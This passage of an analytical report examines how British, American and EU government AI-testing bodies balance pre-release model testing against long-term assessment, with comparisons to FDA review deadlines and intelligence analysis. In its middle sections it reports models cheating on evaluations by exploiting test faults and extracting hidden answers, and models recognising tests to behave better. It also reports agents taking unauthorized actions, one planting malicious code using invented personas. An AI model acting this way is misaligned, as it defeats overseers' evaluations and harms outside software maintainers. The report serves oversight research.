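However, this voluntary arrangement applies only to "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities meet a classified threshold. The order does not publicly define the term, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so outsiders cannot tell how many models the order affects.

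The framework that puts this into practice was ready by its August 1 deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A White House official announced its completion on August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The administration invited Anthropic to discuss the tests at the White House the next day and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google as well.

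The official did not explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House also did not disclose when companies would start using the framework or who had seen it. According to Hale, the advocacy group Protect Democracy criticized the framework. The White House had still not published it in October.

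It is therefore unknown whether any developer has given the government the full 30 days. The framework's effect on CAISI's workload is also uncertain. It could relieve CAISI of some cybersecurity tests if NSA staff do most of the testing, but if the NSA borrows CAISI's testers, those testers will have another set of deadlines.

### How many models the government bodies test

AISI's director reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026. Neither body appears to have published a later total.

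Neither total shows whether testing has sped up. AISI began testing in November 2023, so 30 models in about 25 months is a little over 14 a year. That total could reflect flat demand, with 15 models tested each year, or demand that nearly tripled, from 8 models in the first year to 22 in the second. Beaumont writes that AISI "tested more frontier AI systems than ever before", which suggests growth, but the only number given is a running total, which would rise even if testing had slowed.

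The two totals also can't be compared with each other, because AISI counts models while CAISI counts evaluations, and one model can have several evaluations. For instance, AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI's total may also include models that were already public.

In January 2026, a British member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say, replying that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For 2026, public sources show only that AISI tested at least Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their general release.

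Indirect evidence suggests that the number of models to test has grown. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study of testing methods by AISI researchers, lists the models it used. The list includes 11 models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between April 2025 and March 2026, four in the first six months and seven in the second. The list is incomplete, and several of the later models are specialized versions for programming, which may need less testing than a new flagship. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was releasing models every month or two.

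More developers have also agreed to government testing. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the number of companies with known agreements to five. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remain in force with updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On the day CAISI announced the new agreements, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on societal resilience.

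These agreements make more tests possible but do not commit either body to a set number of tests. The American agreements may also spread the work among agencies. They allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations. Those agencies regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government AI experts that CAISI convenes.

### Why each test takes more work

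Frontier models increasingly work as agents that try something, run software, look at the result and try again, sometimes for many hours. Testers have to decide when to stop them, and usually do so by limiting the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If the model reaches the limit before finishing, testers count the task as failed.

According to AISI, larger compute budgets rarely changed test results until recently, because models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from mistakes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing published in early July 2026, shows that this has changed. Staff gave models successively larger budgets and recorded how many tasks they solved, how reliably and efficiently they solved them, and how difficult the hardest solved tasks were.

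The main experiment McFadyen and colleagues describe covered six Anthropic and OpenAI models and five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on whether its submitted answers were correct, and five with only confirmation that the program had saved them. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. The researchers also used earlier results from two sets of hacking tests, with budgets of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

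Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's self-contained hacking tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. On the software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could complete a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the medical benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

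The token budget also affects AISI's estimate of a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of hacking task that the model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most advanced models, it rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60 percent faster with the larger budget. Tests with small token budgets can therefore mislead both people who study long-term trends and people deciding whether to release a model.

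Longer tasks need more tokens. If H is the time a skilled person needs for a task and T is the smallest number of tokens with which any model solved it, AISI's data roughly fit

T ∝ Hᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.

AISI had earlier estimated, using small budgets, that time horizons for hacking double every 4.7 months. At that pace, the longest tasks that models can complete become about 5.9 times longer in a year, and testing them takes about 3.5 to 5.9 times as many tokens. This projection is rough because AISI has tested the relationship between task length and tokens only for hacking and software engineering, and newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens. Token prices are also falling, so spending may grow more slowly than token use.

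A higher token limit can make testing take much longer. The study's hacking set has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each make 355 attempts. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the whole set uses at most 0.89 billion tokens. With a limit of 50 million, it could use up to 17.75 billion, though successful attempts stop early. If a shared connection allowed 2 million tokens a minute (an invented figure), the set would take at most about seven hours with the lower limit. With the higher limit, it could take six days without a break, which is too long for testers who have three working days.

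Testers also have to replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do. AISI has had the same problem with its own tests. In the spring of 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

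Harder replacements can be expensive. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, one that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

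Cheating makes the results harder to interpret. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. METR (2026) shows how much this can matter. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test or extracted hidden information about the answers. METR then estimated the length of task, again in human working time, that the model could complete half the time:

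| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores and on the general trend in AI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

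A pass rate alone cannot reveal this kind of problem, so someone has to examine what the model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how safely they behave, and that software bugs can distort the results. Transcripts of long attempts take more time to read, although AI tools can do some of the reading.

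Models may also behave better when they recognize a test, which especially weakens the evidence from deception tests (Apollo Research, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16 percent of Apollo's samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The drop is not necessarily reassuring. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi, warns that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Testers therefore need more realistic tests, or ways to study what happens inside the model.

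More capable models also need better containment. During AISI's hacking tests in 2026, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Ticong. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. On October 1, AISI described the security changes it had made since the tests and the work that remained.

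A shorter test window does little to reduce much of this work, because staff build harder tasks and secure their computers beforehand and may keep reading transcripts afterward. Larger token budgets mainly use money and computing power rather than staff time. AISI is trying to reduce both staff work and computing costs. It has released a tool that stops a test when the results are precise enough and another that helps staff follow an agent's work, and it is developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. It does not appear to have published how much staff time these tools save.

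## Whether testing and long-term assessment compete for staff, money and computing power

Heavier testing reduces long-term assessment only if both need the same staff, money or computing power. The evidence that they do differs between the three bodies. AISI has separate teams for some long-term work, and it probably finds specialists harder to get than money. CAISI has so little money that extra testing probably leaves less for everything else. The EU AI Office is also short of staff, but it does not routinely test models before release, so its long-term work competes mainly with enforcement.

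### What each body has to spend

AISI has by far the largest known budget. The AI Security Institute puts it at £66 million a financial year. DSIT (2026), the annual report of AISI's parent department, gives £240 million for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. The two figures may cover different things, since the £240 million comes only from the department's research budget. Neither source divides the money between testing and other work.

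A change of government has since made the British budget less certain. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded the department and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, a period that spans three generations of frontier models. The magazine reported no new budget figure for AISI.

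American figures are harder to compare because some include a loan. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The center also had a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The appropriation plus half the loan comes to $15 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* uses this total and reports that AISI has almost six times as much. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, counts only the $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget.

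At an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, the published figures give these ratios:

| British figure | American figure | AISI's budget as a multiple of CAISI's |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million ($88 million) | $15 million, with the loan | 5.9 |
| £66 million ($88 million) | $10 million, without the loan | 8.8 |
| £60 million ($80 million) | $15 million, with the loan | 5.3 |
| £60 million ($80 million) | $10 million, without the loan | 8.0 |

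The 2026 fiscal year ended on September 30, so the smaller American figure is probably the better estimate of what CAISI has now. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, and some lawmakers have proposed more.

According to IFP, the loan was for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, developing best practices and doing related technical research. CAISI therefore could not freely move that money, a third of its 2026 funds, to long-term studies. The 2027 request would fund both kinds of work from a single extra $16 million, which would pay for rapid tests of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. If Congress approves the money without dividing it up, managers will have to decide how much each task gets.

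The same amount of testing takes up a larger share of a smaller budget. If a year of pre-release tests cost $5 million, an invented figure, that would be about 6 percent of AISI's $88 million, but a third of CAISI's budget with the loan and half of it without. CAISI may save money by testing less deeply. Transformer points out that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence, because CAISI may report its findings confidentially.

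The European Commission does not appear to publish a separate budget for the AI Office's safety unit, so staff numbers are the substitute measure here. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. Stan counted 36 in July 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarizes a September *New York Times* article that put the number at about 40. Vacancies or different ways of counting could easily explain the differences.

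Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Office's safety unit and its regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts across both in 2027. That would still be well short of the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030, in a report that Christoph cites. The new staff will also have more work to do, because the Office has opened channels for complaints from businesses, citizens and whistleblowers.

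### Staff who can do both kinds of work

CAISI is probably too small to have separate staff for testing and long-term analysis. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, but gives no headcount. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for at most 28 people and $15 million for about 42, with nothing left for computing or contractors. The center has also lost staff and has no permanent director, according to ABC News.

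IFP expects CAISI's engineers to build tests first, after which managers could reassign them to other priorities, such as running the tests. This plan depends on tests running for many years before they need a major update, but AISI's main set of hacking tasks was close to its limit less than three years after the institute began testing. If tests need replacing that quickly, engineers will have to keep building new ones and may never be free for other work.

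IFP's plan also puts long-term work and testing in the same budget line. The think tank estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out its whole remit, including $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations. If the center had only $26 million, IFP expects it would run its core evaluations and do basic research on foreign AI use and international competition, but have little capacity left to help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects. These are an outside group's estimates, but they suggest that a small center would cut its help to intelligence agencies first.

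AISI has more room to specialize, and its Strategic Awareness team does mainly long-term assessment. AISI's recruitment notice *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* (2025) describes a team that studies where AI is heading, tracks key indicators and warning signals, writes briefs for government decision makers, and helps officials prepare for advanced AI. Researchers may interview experts, review literature, run surveys, make forecasts or analyze model evaluation results. Depending on their background, they may lead work on capability trends, the labor market or loss of control.

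The team seems to have grown. An earlier notice, AISI's *Strategic Awareness*, sought someone to lead research on scenarios for the development of artificial general intelligence and said this person might build a team. The later notice describes the team as steadily growing. If so, AISI was adding staff for long-term assessment while it was also testing more models, which is some evidence that neither was crowding out the other.

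Neither notice gives the team's size. AISI does not appear to have published it elsewhere, or to have published how staff divide their time between pre-release tests and long-term assessment. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls AISI's testing team the biggest in any government-backed AI body, but it doesn't give a number either.

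Besides Strategic Awareness, AISI has a team that develops threat models for AI agents and works with national security officials, according to a job advertisement for *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*. Separate teams like these make testing less likely to crowd out long-term assessment, because a manager facing a testing deadline gains little by borrowing someone whose skills are in surveys and forecasting. The manager has more reason to borrow experts in biology or hacking, who can both attack a new model's safeguards and work out how a criminal might use it.

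AISI seems to share staff between testing and long-term assessment. Its main long-term publication, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), names 66 contributors, and the institute says it has just over 100 technical staff. Some contributors were probably editors or policy staff, and many may have spent only a few days on the report, but the list is too long and varied to come from a forecasting team alone.

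The contributors include AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who is also the prime minister's AI adviser; its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving; and its research director, Christopher Summerfield. If these managers oversee both the tests and the long-term studies, a busy month of releases could delay a study even if no researchers are moved off it.

Hiring more people would help, and AISI can probably afford some. Its Strategic Awareness notice offered total packages of £65,000 to £145,000. A hundred people on the highest package would cost £14.5 million a year, less than a quarter of AISI's £66 million, before pensions and other employment costs. The institute also has to pay for computing, research grants, and its policy and operations teams out of that money.

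Suitable people are scarce, however. Candidates needed a security clearance that requires at least two years' residence in Britain, and the earlier notice largely restricted the job to British nationals. The EU has also had trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the Office had not yet hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. One of the specialists it recruited, Friederike Grosse-Holz, came from AISI. At least in the short term, governments will take some of their staff from each other.

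The Strategic Awareness team may also face a milder version of the same problem internally. In its notice, the team asks for "rapid deep dives" and people who enjoy "fast feedback loops", so it seems to do much of its work quickly. Requests for briefs could displace its slower studies even if testers never borrowed its staff. Simon warned of the same danger for planning units whose advice others value.

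### Computing power

Testing and long-term assessment probably compete more for staff than for computing power. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in Britain's public research facilities. Those machines are of limited use for testing a closed model before release, because the developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and gives testers remote access. AISI can use them for its own experiments and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer's usage limits may slow a pre-release test but don't affect a long-term study of open-weight models.

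IFP budgets computing at 8 percent of CAISI's staff and overhead costs, or roughly $6 million of the $84 million total. That may be too little, because tests of AI agents now need so many tokens. If a center has one computing budget for everything, expensive tests could use up money it would otherwise spend on trend studies or staff.

### Test results as data for long-term assessment

Testing and long-term assessment do not necessarily compete when they share staff, because tests produce much of the data that long-term assessment needs. Without tests, government analysts would have to rely on companies' claims and outside benchmarks. Time spent testing models can also provide data for a study of trends, so a body that tested fewer models might understand less about how AI is developing.

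The Frontier AI Trends Report, which AISI published in December 2025, is the best example. It combines two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI gave successive models the same tasks, usually ten times each, and calculated their success rates. Staff plotted the results by release date and drew a line that rises only when a new model beats all earlier ones. For hacking, they also estimated time horizons, using a 50 percent success rate.

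In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5 percent of the software tasks that take a person at least an hour. AISI reported that the figure was over 40 percent by mid-2025. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone rose from less than 10 minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. Some safeguards also improved. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a way around one model's defenses against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. This result compares only two models, so it is much weaker evidence of a trend than the task results.

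AISI's leaders also had some reason to value this work. DSIT names the Trends Report as a key achievement of the institute's year, and its top official mentions the report alongside the number of models tested. This makes it less likely that the institute got credit only for testing.

In February 2026, new tests led AISI's staff to shorten their estimated doubling time for hacking from eight months to 4.7, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. After a year at the new rate, models could complete tasks about twice as long as they could at the old rate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then greatly exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. In July, AISI reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from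 six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Routine tests can also produce unplanned evidence for research on loss of control. After agents took unauthorized actions during AISI's hacking tests in 2026, the institute examined why one of them, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an attack on the software supply chain. It also ran simulations and reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in them more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

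### What testing does not provide

Trends based on tests cover only what was tested. AISI warns that the Trends Report is not a forecast and that its evaluations miss some of the factors that determine a model's real-world effect. The chapter on society needed other kinds of evidence. It reports that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, which no pre-release test could have revealed. The report also relied on outside data for the gap between open and closed models.

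Trend studies also need comparable tests, so analysts have to give every model the same tools and number of tokens. Pre-release testers want to know the worst that a model can do, so they should give it the best tools and plenty of tokens, even if that makes the test different from the last one. For the Trends Report, AISI spent two weeks improving the software that connects a model to its tools, and the same model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points. If staff had used the better software only with the next model, the gain would have looked like progress in the model.

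For this reason, AISI keeps to the low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures the trend in models' hacking ability. Testers with only a few days may therefore have to choose between a run comparable with earlier ones and another attempt to find the most the model can do.

A fixed set of tasks becomes too easy as models improve. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the hacking tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, and GPT-5.5 did so at five of them. AISI therefore needs longer tasks, and experts have to attempt them to establish how long they take. AISI has timings from human experts for just over a third of its existing tasks, with only a few timings for the longest six. Testing more models doesn't produce these timings, so someone has to fund and organize the expert attempts separately.

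Analysts also have to decide what the results mean. For the 4.7-month estimate, AISI's staff started the trend in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and included only the most capable models at each point. They then recalculated the estimate leaving out one model at a time, and got results between 4.1 and 5.0 months. They made the estimate in February but did not publish it until May, by which time two new models had broken the trend. The delay may have had nothing to do with testing, and officials may have seen the estimate earlier. But more test results would not have sped up the analysis.

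Much of the data could also come from tests after release. Staff can add a public model to a trend line weeks later and get the same result. Early access adds most when a developer restricts a model or gives testers versions that the public never gets. For example, AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview and learned that hacking ability can jump between versions of the same model. The value of the data is therefore a strong reason to test many models in the same way, but a weaker reason to test each one before release.

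## Evidence from drug regulators and intelligence agencies

When testing and long-term assessment need the same people, a manager has to decide which comes first. The third premise is that managers usually choose the work with a deadline. AISI and CAISI are only about three years old and have published no record of such decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the American intelligence agencies have had to balance urgent and long-term work for decades, and outsiders have studied how they did it. Their experience supports the premise, though the evidence from intelligence is more direct than the evidence from drug regulation.

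### Review deadlines at the FDA

Companies cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. For the two decades before 1992, the agency had no time limit for deciding. According to the National Academies, patients' groups wanted faster access to treatments, companies wanted to start selling sooner, the FDA needed money for more reviewers, and some members of Congress worried that the country was falling behind Europe. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to review times.

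By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

No law requires the agency to meet these deadlines. The pressure comes from the fee program, which Congress has to renew every five years after negotiations that involve the industry. A committee explains in the Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) that companies would push for changes in the next round if the FDA kept missing its goals. Some FDA staff told the committee they worried that the agency would have to cut jobs if a dissatisfied industry managed to end the fees. Their managers described the goals as ordinary targets that any responsible agency should have.

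### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that received more time and scrutiny. FDA officials disputed their study.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) tested whether deadlines changed the timing of decisions in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a larger follow-up covering a longer period. They found that approvals bunched up at the deadline, compared with the weeks on either side and with the same point in a review before deadlines existed. Drugs approved just before a deadline also had more safety withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts once they were on the market.

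Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs late in a review. Based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, they think reviewers short of time give too little attention to a drug's label and to plans for managing its risks. They also explain that an agency might accept this because anyone can see a missed deadline and the punishment can follow quickly, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and hard to measure, and may take years to appear.

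The statistical result is contested. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reran the analysis after correcting what they describe as clear errors in the data and adding variables the original had left out. They found that the link between deadlines and later safety problems was then "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was among the FDA officials who had challenged the 2008 study, so the agency had a stake in the answer, but that does not make the corrections wrong. Reviewers may also take until the deadline on the drugs that are hardest to judge, and those drugs might cause more safety problems later however long the review lasted.

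A separate study in *JAMA* found a similar link among 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. After approval, 32 percent of them had a safety event, and the rate of events was significantly higher for drugs approved near the deadline, as Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. This makes it less likely that errors in one team's data explain the whole pattern, but it does not rule out that harder cases take longer.

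Even if deadlines did make approvals worse, these studies would support only part of the third premise, because they concern the quality of the work that had the deadline. The equivalent for an AI institute would be a rushed pre-release test that missed a dangerous capability, whereas crowding out means that other work doesn't get done.

### Safety monitoring after approval

The FDA's nearest equivalent to long-term assessment is its monitoring of drugs already on sale. Trials before approval are usually too small and short to reveal every danger. The arthritis drug Vioxx, for example, was sold for years before being withdrawn in 2004 over the risk of heart attack and stroke, according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*. After this and other cases, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to examine the whole drug safety system.

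The committee concluded that the fee program was "excessively oriented toward supporting speed of approval and insufficiently attentive to safety". Between 1996 and 2004, the number of fee-funded review positions rose from 600 to 1,320, while the office that monitored drugs after approval grew from 52 people to 90. The number of fee-funded review positions per person in that office rose from about 11.5 to 14.7.

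These figures exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, because people outside the safety office also worked on the safety of approved drugs. The FDA estimated that in 2004 the equivalent of 393 full-time staff worked on safety after approval, compared with 700 on safety before approval. But the safety office was short of money for research. Its program for commissioning studies of drug risks had about $1 million a year, which the Institute of Medicine committee considered too little to complete one major study. The committee thought the program needed at least $10 million.

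This is weaker evidence for the third premise than it first appears. The safety office grew, so its output may have grown too, and nobody can observe how large that output would have been without the fee program. Legal limits on spending also contributed to the imbalance, and these had little to do with how managers set priorities. In the first two versions of the program, Congress barred the FDA from spending any fees on safety work after approval. The third version, in 2002, allowed a small amount for certain drugs in their first two or three years on the market. Even a manager who cared more about long-term safety than about deadlines could not have moved the money. The committee did not object to performance goals in principle and was most troubled by the spending restrictions.

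It found that reviews moved too fast for staff to consistently ask the FDA's outside advisers about safety after approval or the need for further studies. This finding does fit the premise closely, because the spending rules allowed this work but staff lacked the time for it.

### What changed after 2007

Congress gave the FDA much stronger powers over approved drugs in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. Between 1990 and 2004, companies had agreed to do about 90 percent of the studies they carried out after approval, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. The new law let the FDA require more of these studies. Congress also ordered a national system for finding drug risks in health records, which the FDA began building in 2008 as Sentinel.

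Another change gave safety work its own deadlines. When the FDA wants a new warning on a label, it now negotiates with the company on a fixed timetable and can impose the change if they don't agree. After the law passed, the FDA predicted that monitoring drugs after approval would eventually require about as many staff as reviewing them beforehand. Based on 2004 safety staffing, that would have meant adding about 300 people.

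The best later evidence on the law's results is mixed. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2025) compared drugs approved before and after the law took effect. The study followed 560 drugs approved from 2001 through 2019 and measured the time until the FDA first withdrew a drug for safety reasons, added its most serious kind of warning or issued a safety communication. The FDA had taken at least one of these actions for about 23 percent of the drugs through 2024.

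AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that, after the law, the estimated time to the first action was 40 percent of its previous length, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15 to 107 percent. The data are therefore compatible with a very large improvement or with none. For the 91 drugs that had an action within five years of approval, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, a statistically significant change.

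Earlier action could mean that the FDA was finding problems sooner, or that more of the newer drugs had problems to find, since the agency was approving a growing number through faster routes that accept more limited evidence. Doernberg and colleagues did not design the study to separate these causes. They did find earlier safety actions for drugs whose makers had to carry out further studies as a condition of approval, as one would expect if the new powers helped.

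The FDA has rarely punished companies that fail to complete required studies. RAPS's *FDA Disputes Article* describes a search of the agency's warning letters since 2012 that found only one about this, sent to the drug company Merck over missed dates. The FDA says it first gives companies a chance to correct problems voluntarily. Companies therefore face much less pressure to meet deadlines for long-term work than the FDA does to meet its review goals.

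### Daily briefings and long-term research in intelligence

Intelligence agencies distinguish between current intelligence and strategic analysis. Current intelligence meets the immediate needs of officials and military commanders, often through short articles on the day's events. Strategic analysis addresses broader, longer-term questions, such as which political and social trends will shape future threats. The same analysts often do both.

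President George W. Bush appointed a commission to study intelligence agencies' work on weapons of mass destruction, which they had badly misjudged in Iraq. The *Overview* of the commission's 2005 report described the agencies as "buried beneath an avalanche of demands" for current intelligence. The report's *Analysis* chapter says that managers and analysts repeatedly complained they could not find time for long-term research. One reason was that agencies often rewarded analysts more for the number of pieces they wrote than for depth or quality. The most sought-after place for a piece was the President's Daily Brief, a collection of short articles for the president.

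One analyst who worked on Iraq gave up long-term research when the demand for current reports became too great. He then stopped reading the intelligence that arrived each day, and a junior colleague who knew nothing about Iraqi weapons programs picked out reports that might interest him.

The commission also found that the drive to fill daily publications could "crowd out" strategic work on military and proliferation issues. Technical studies were too cumbersome for the daily brief, and their absence from it probably led analysts to think such work mattered less. This closely resembles the multitask model, in which workers neglect tasks their employer does not measure.

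The commission relied largely on interviews, and analysts explaining a famous failure had some reason to blame their workload. The commission acknowledged that the Iraq analyst was an unusually dramatic case, and it kept its statistics on the problem classified. However, the House and Senate intelligence committees had already noted that daily demands made long-term analysis difficult. These accounts give the third premise its most direct support from older agencies, because they describe people who wanted to do long-term work and dropped it for something more urgent.

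### A protected unit and its later history

The commission proposed a long-term research unit that would "wall off" its analysts from daily demands. It wanted to put the unit in the National Intelligence Council, a small body that writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies. Some analysts would be permanent, but at least half would come from other agencies, typically for two years or the length of one project. These temporary analysts would arrive knowing what officials currently needed and return to their old jobs with deeper knowledge.

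Rotation was meant to prevent the isolation that Simon had warned about in planning units. The agencies had already had this problem with the council's predecessor, the Office of National Estimates. It did only strategic work, and William Colby, the director of central intelligence, abolished it in 1973 because he thought it had become an ivory tower. Treverton (2018), a former chair of the council, describes this in *Seeking for Strategy*.

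The Bush administration accepted the commission's aim but did not at first adopt its design. *Bush Administration Actions To Implement WMD Commission Recommendations* (White House, 2005) says the objective is sound and that the administration will explore several ways of reaching it. The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, was given the job. In a progress report the following year, ODNI described a Long Range Analysis Unit inside the council, much as the commission had wanted. The unit had finished an assessment of the spread of democracy worldwide and had started several other projects. The staff of the President's Daily Brief had also formed a team to ensure that long-term issues reached the president.

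Protection seems to have worked for the people inside the unit, which lasted almost two decades. Under its later name, the Strategic Futures Group, it did most of the work on *Global Trends*, a public report that looks decades ahead. For the 2017 edition, council officers traveled to more than 30 countries and consulted about 2,000 people. The group also studied slow-moving subjects such as climate change, food, water and health, which did not fit into any one officer's area.

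The reorganization that led to the protected unit also increased short-term work for the rest of the council. When Congress created ODNI, the council unexpectedly became responsible for supporting White House policy meetings with current intelligence. In 2016 it produced about 700 papers, more than half of them memos to the national security adviser or other senior White House officials. Treverton, who had led the council, says that these requests "drove out time for more strategic analysis", although some of the memos dealt with strategic questions. He gives no comparable count from before the reform, so the size of the loss is unknown.

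In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was abolishing the Strategic Futures Group. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and of promoting a partisan agenda in a draft of the next *Global Trends*. According to ABC17 News, the document gives no evidence for the charge about the draft. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that the closure was part of a reorganization meant to cut ODNI's staff from nearly 2,000 in February to about 1,300. Gabbard also told the agencies' advanced research arm to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts.

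The unit emptied because a senior official decided that she did not want it, not because urgent requests crowded out its work. Shielding a unit from daily demands does not protect it from such a decision.

### How far the comparison holds

The FDA's experience suggests that a deadline can put strong pressure on an agency even when nobody can legally enforce it. FDA managers had to consider the next negotiation with industry. Managers at AISI and CAISI have a similar reason to be quick, because they need developers' goodwill to get the next model. But there appears to be no public case of a developer cutting off a government tester for being slow, and the best-known threat to AISI's access, in September 2026, came from the Trump administration.

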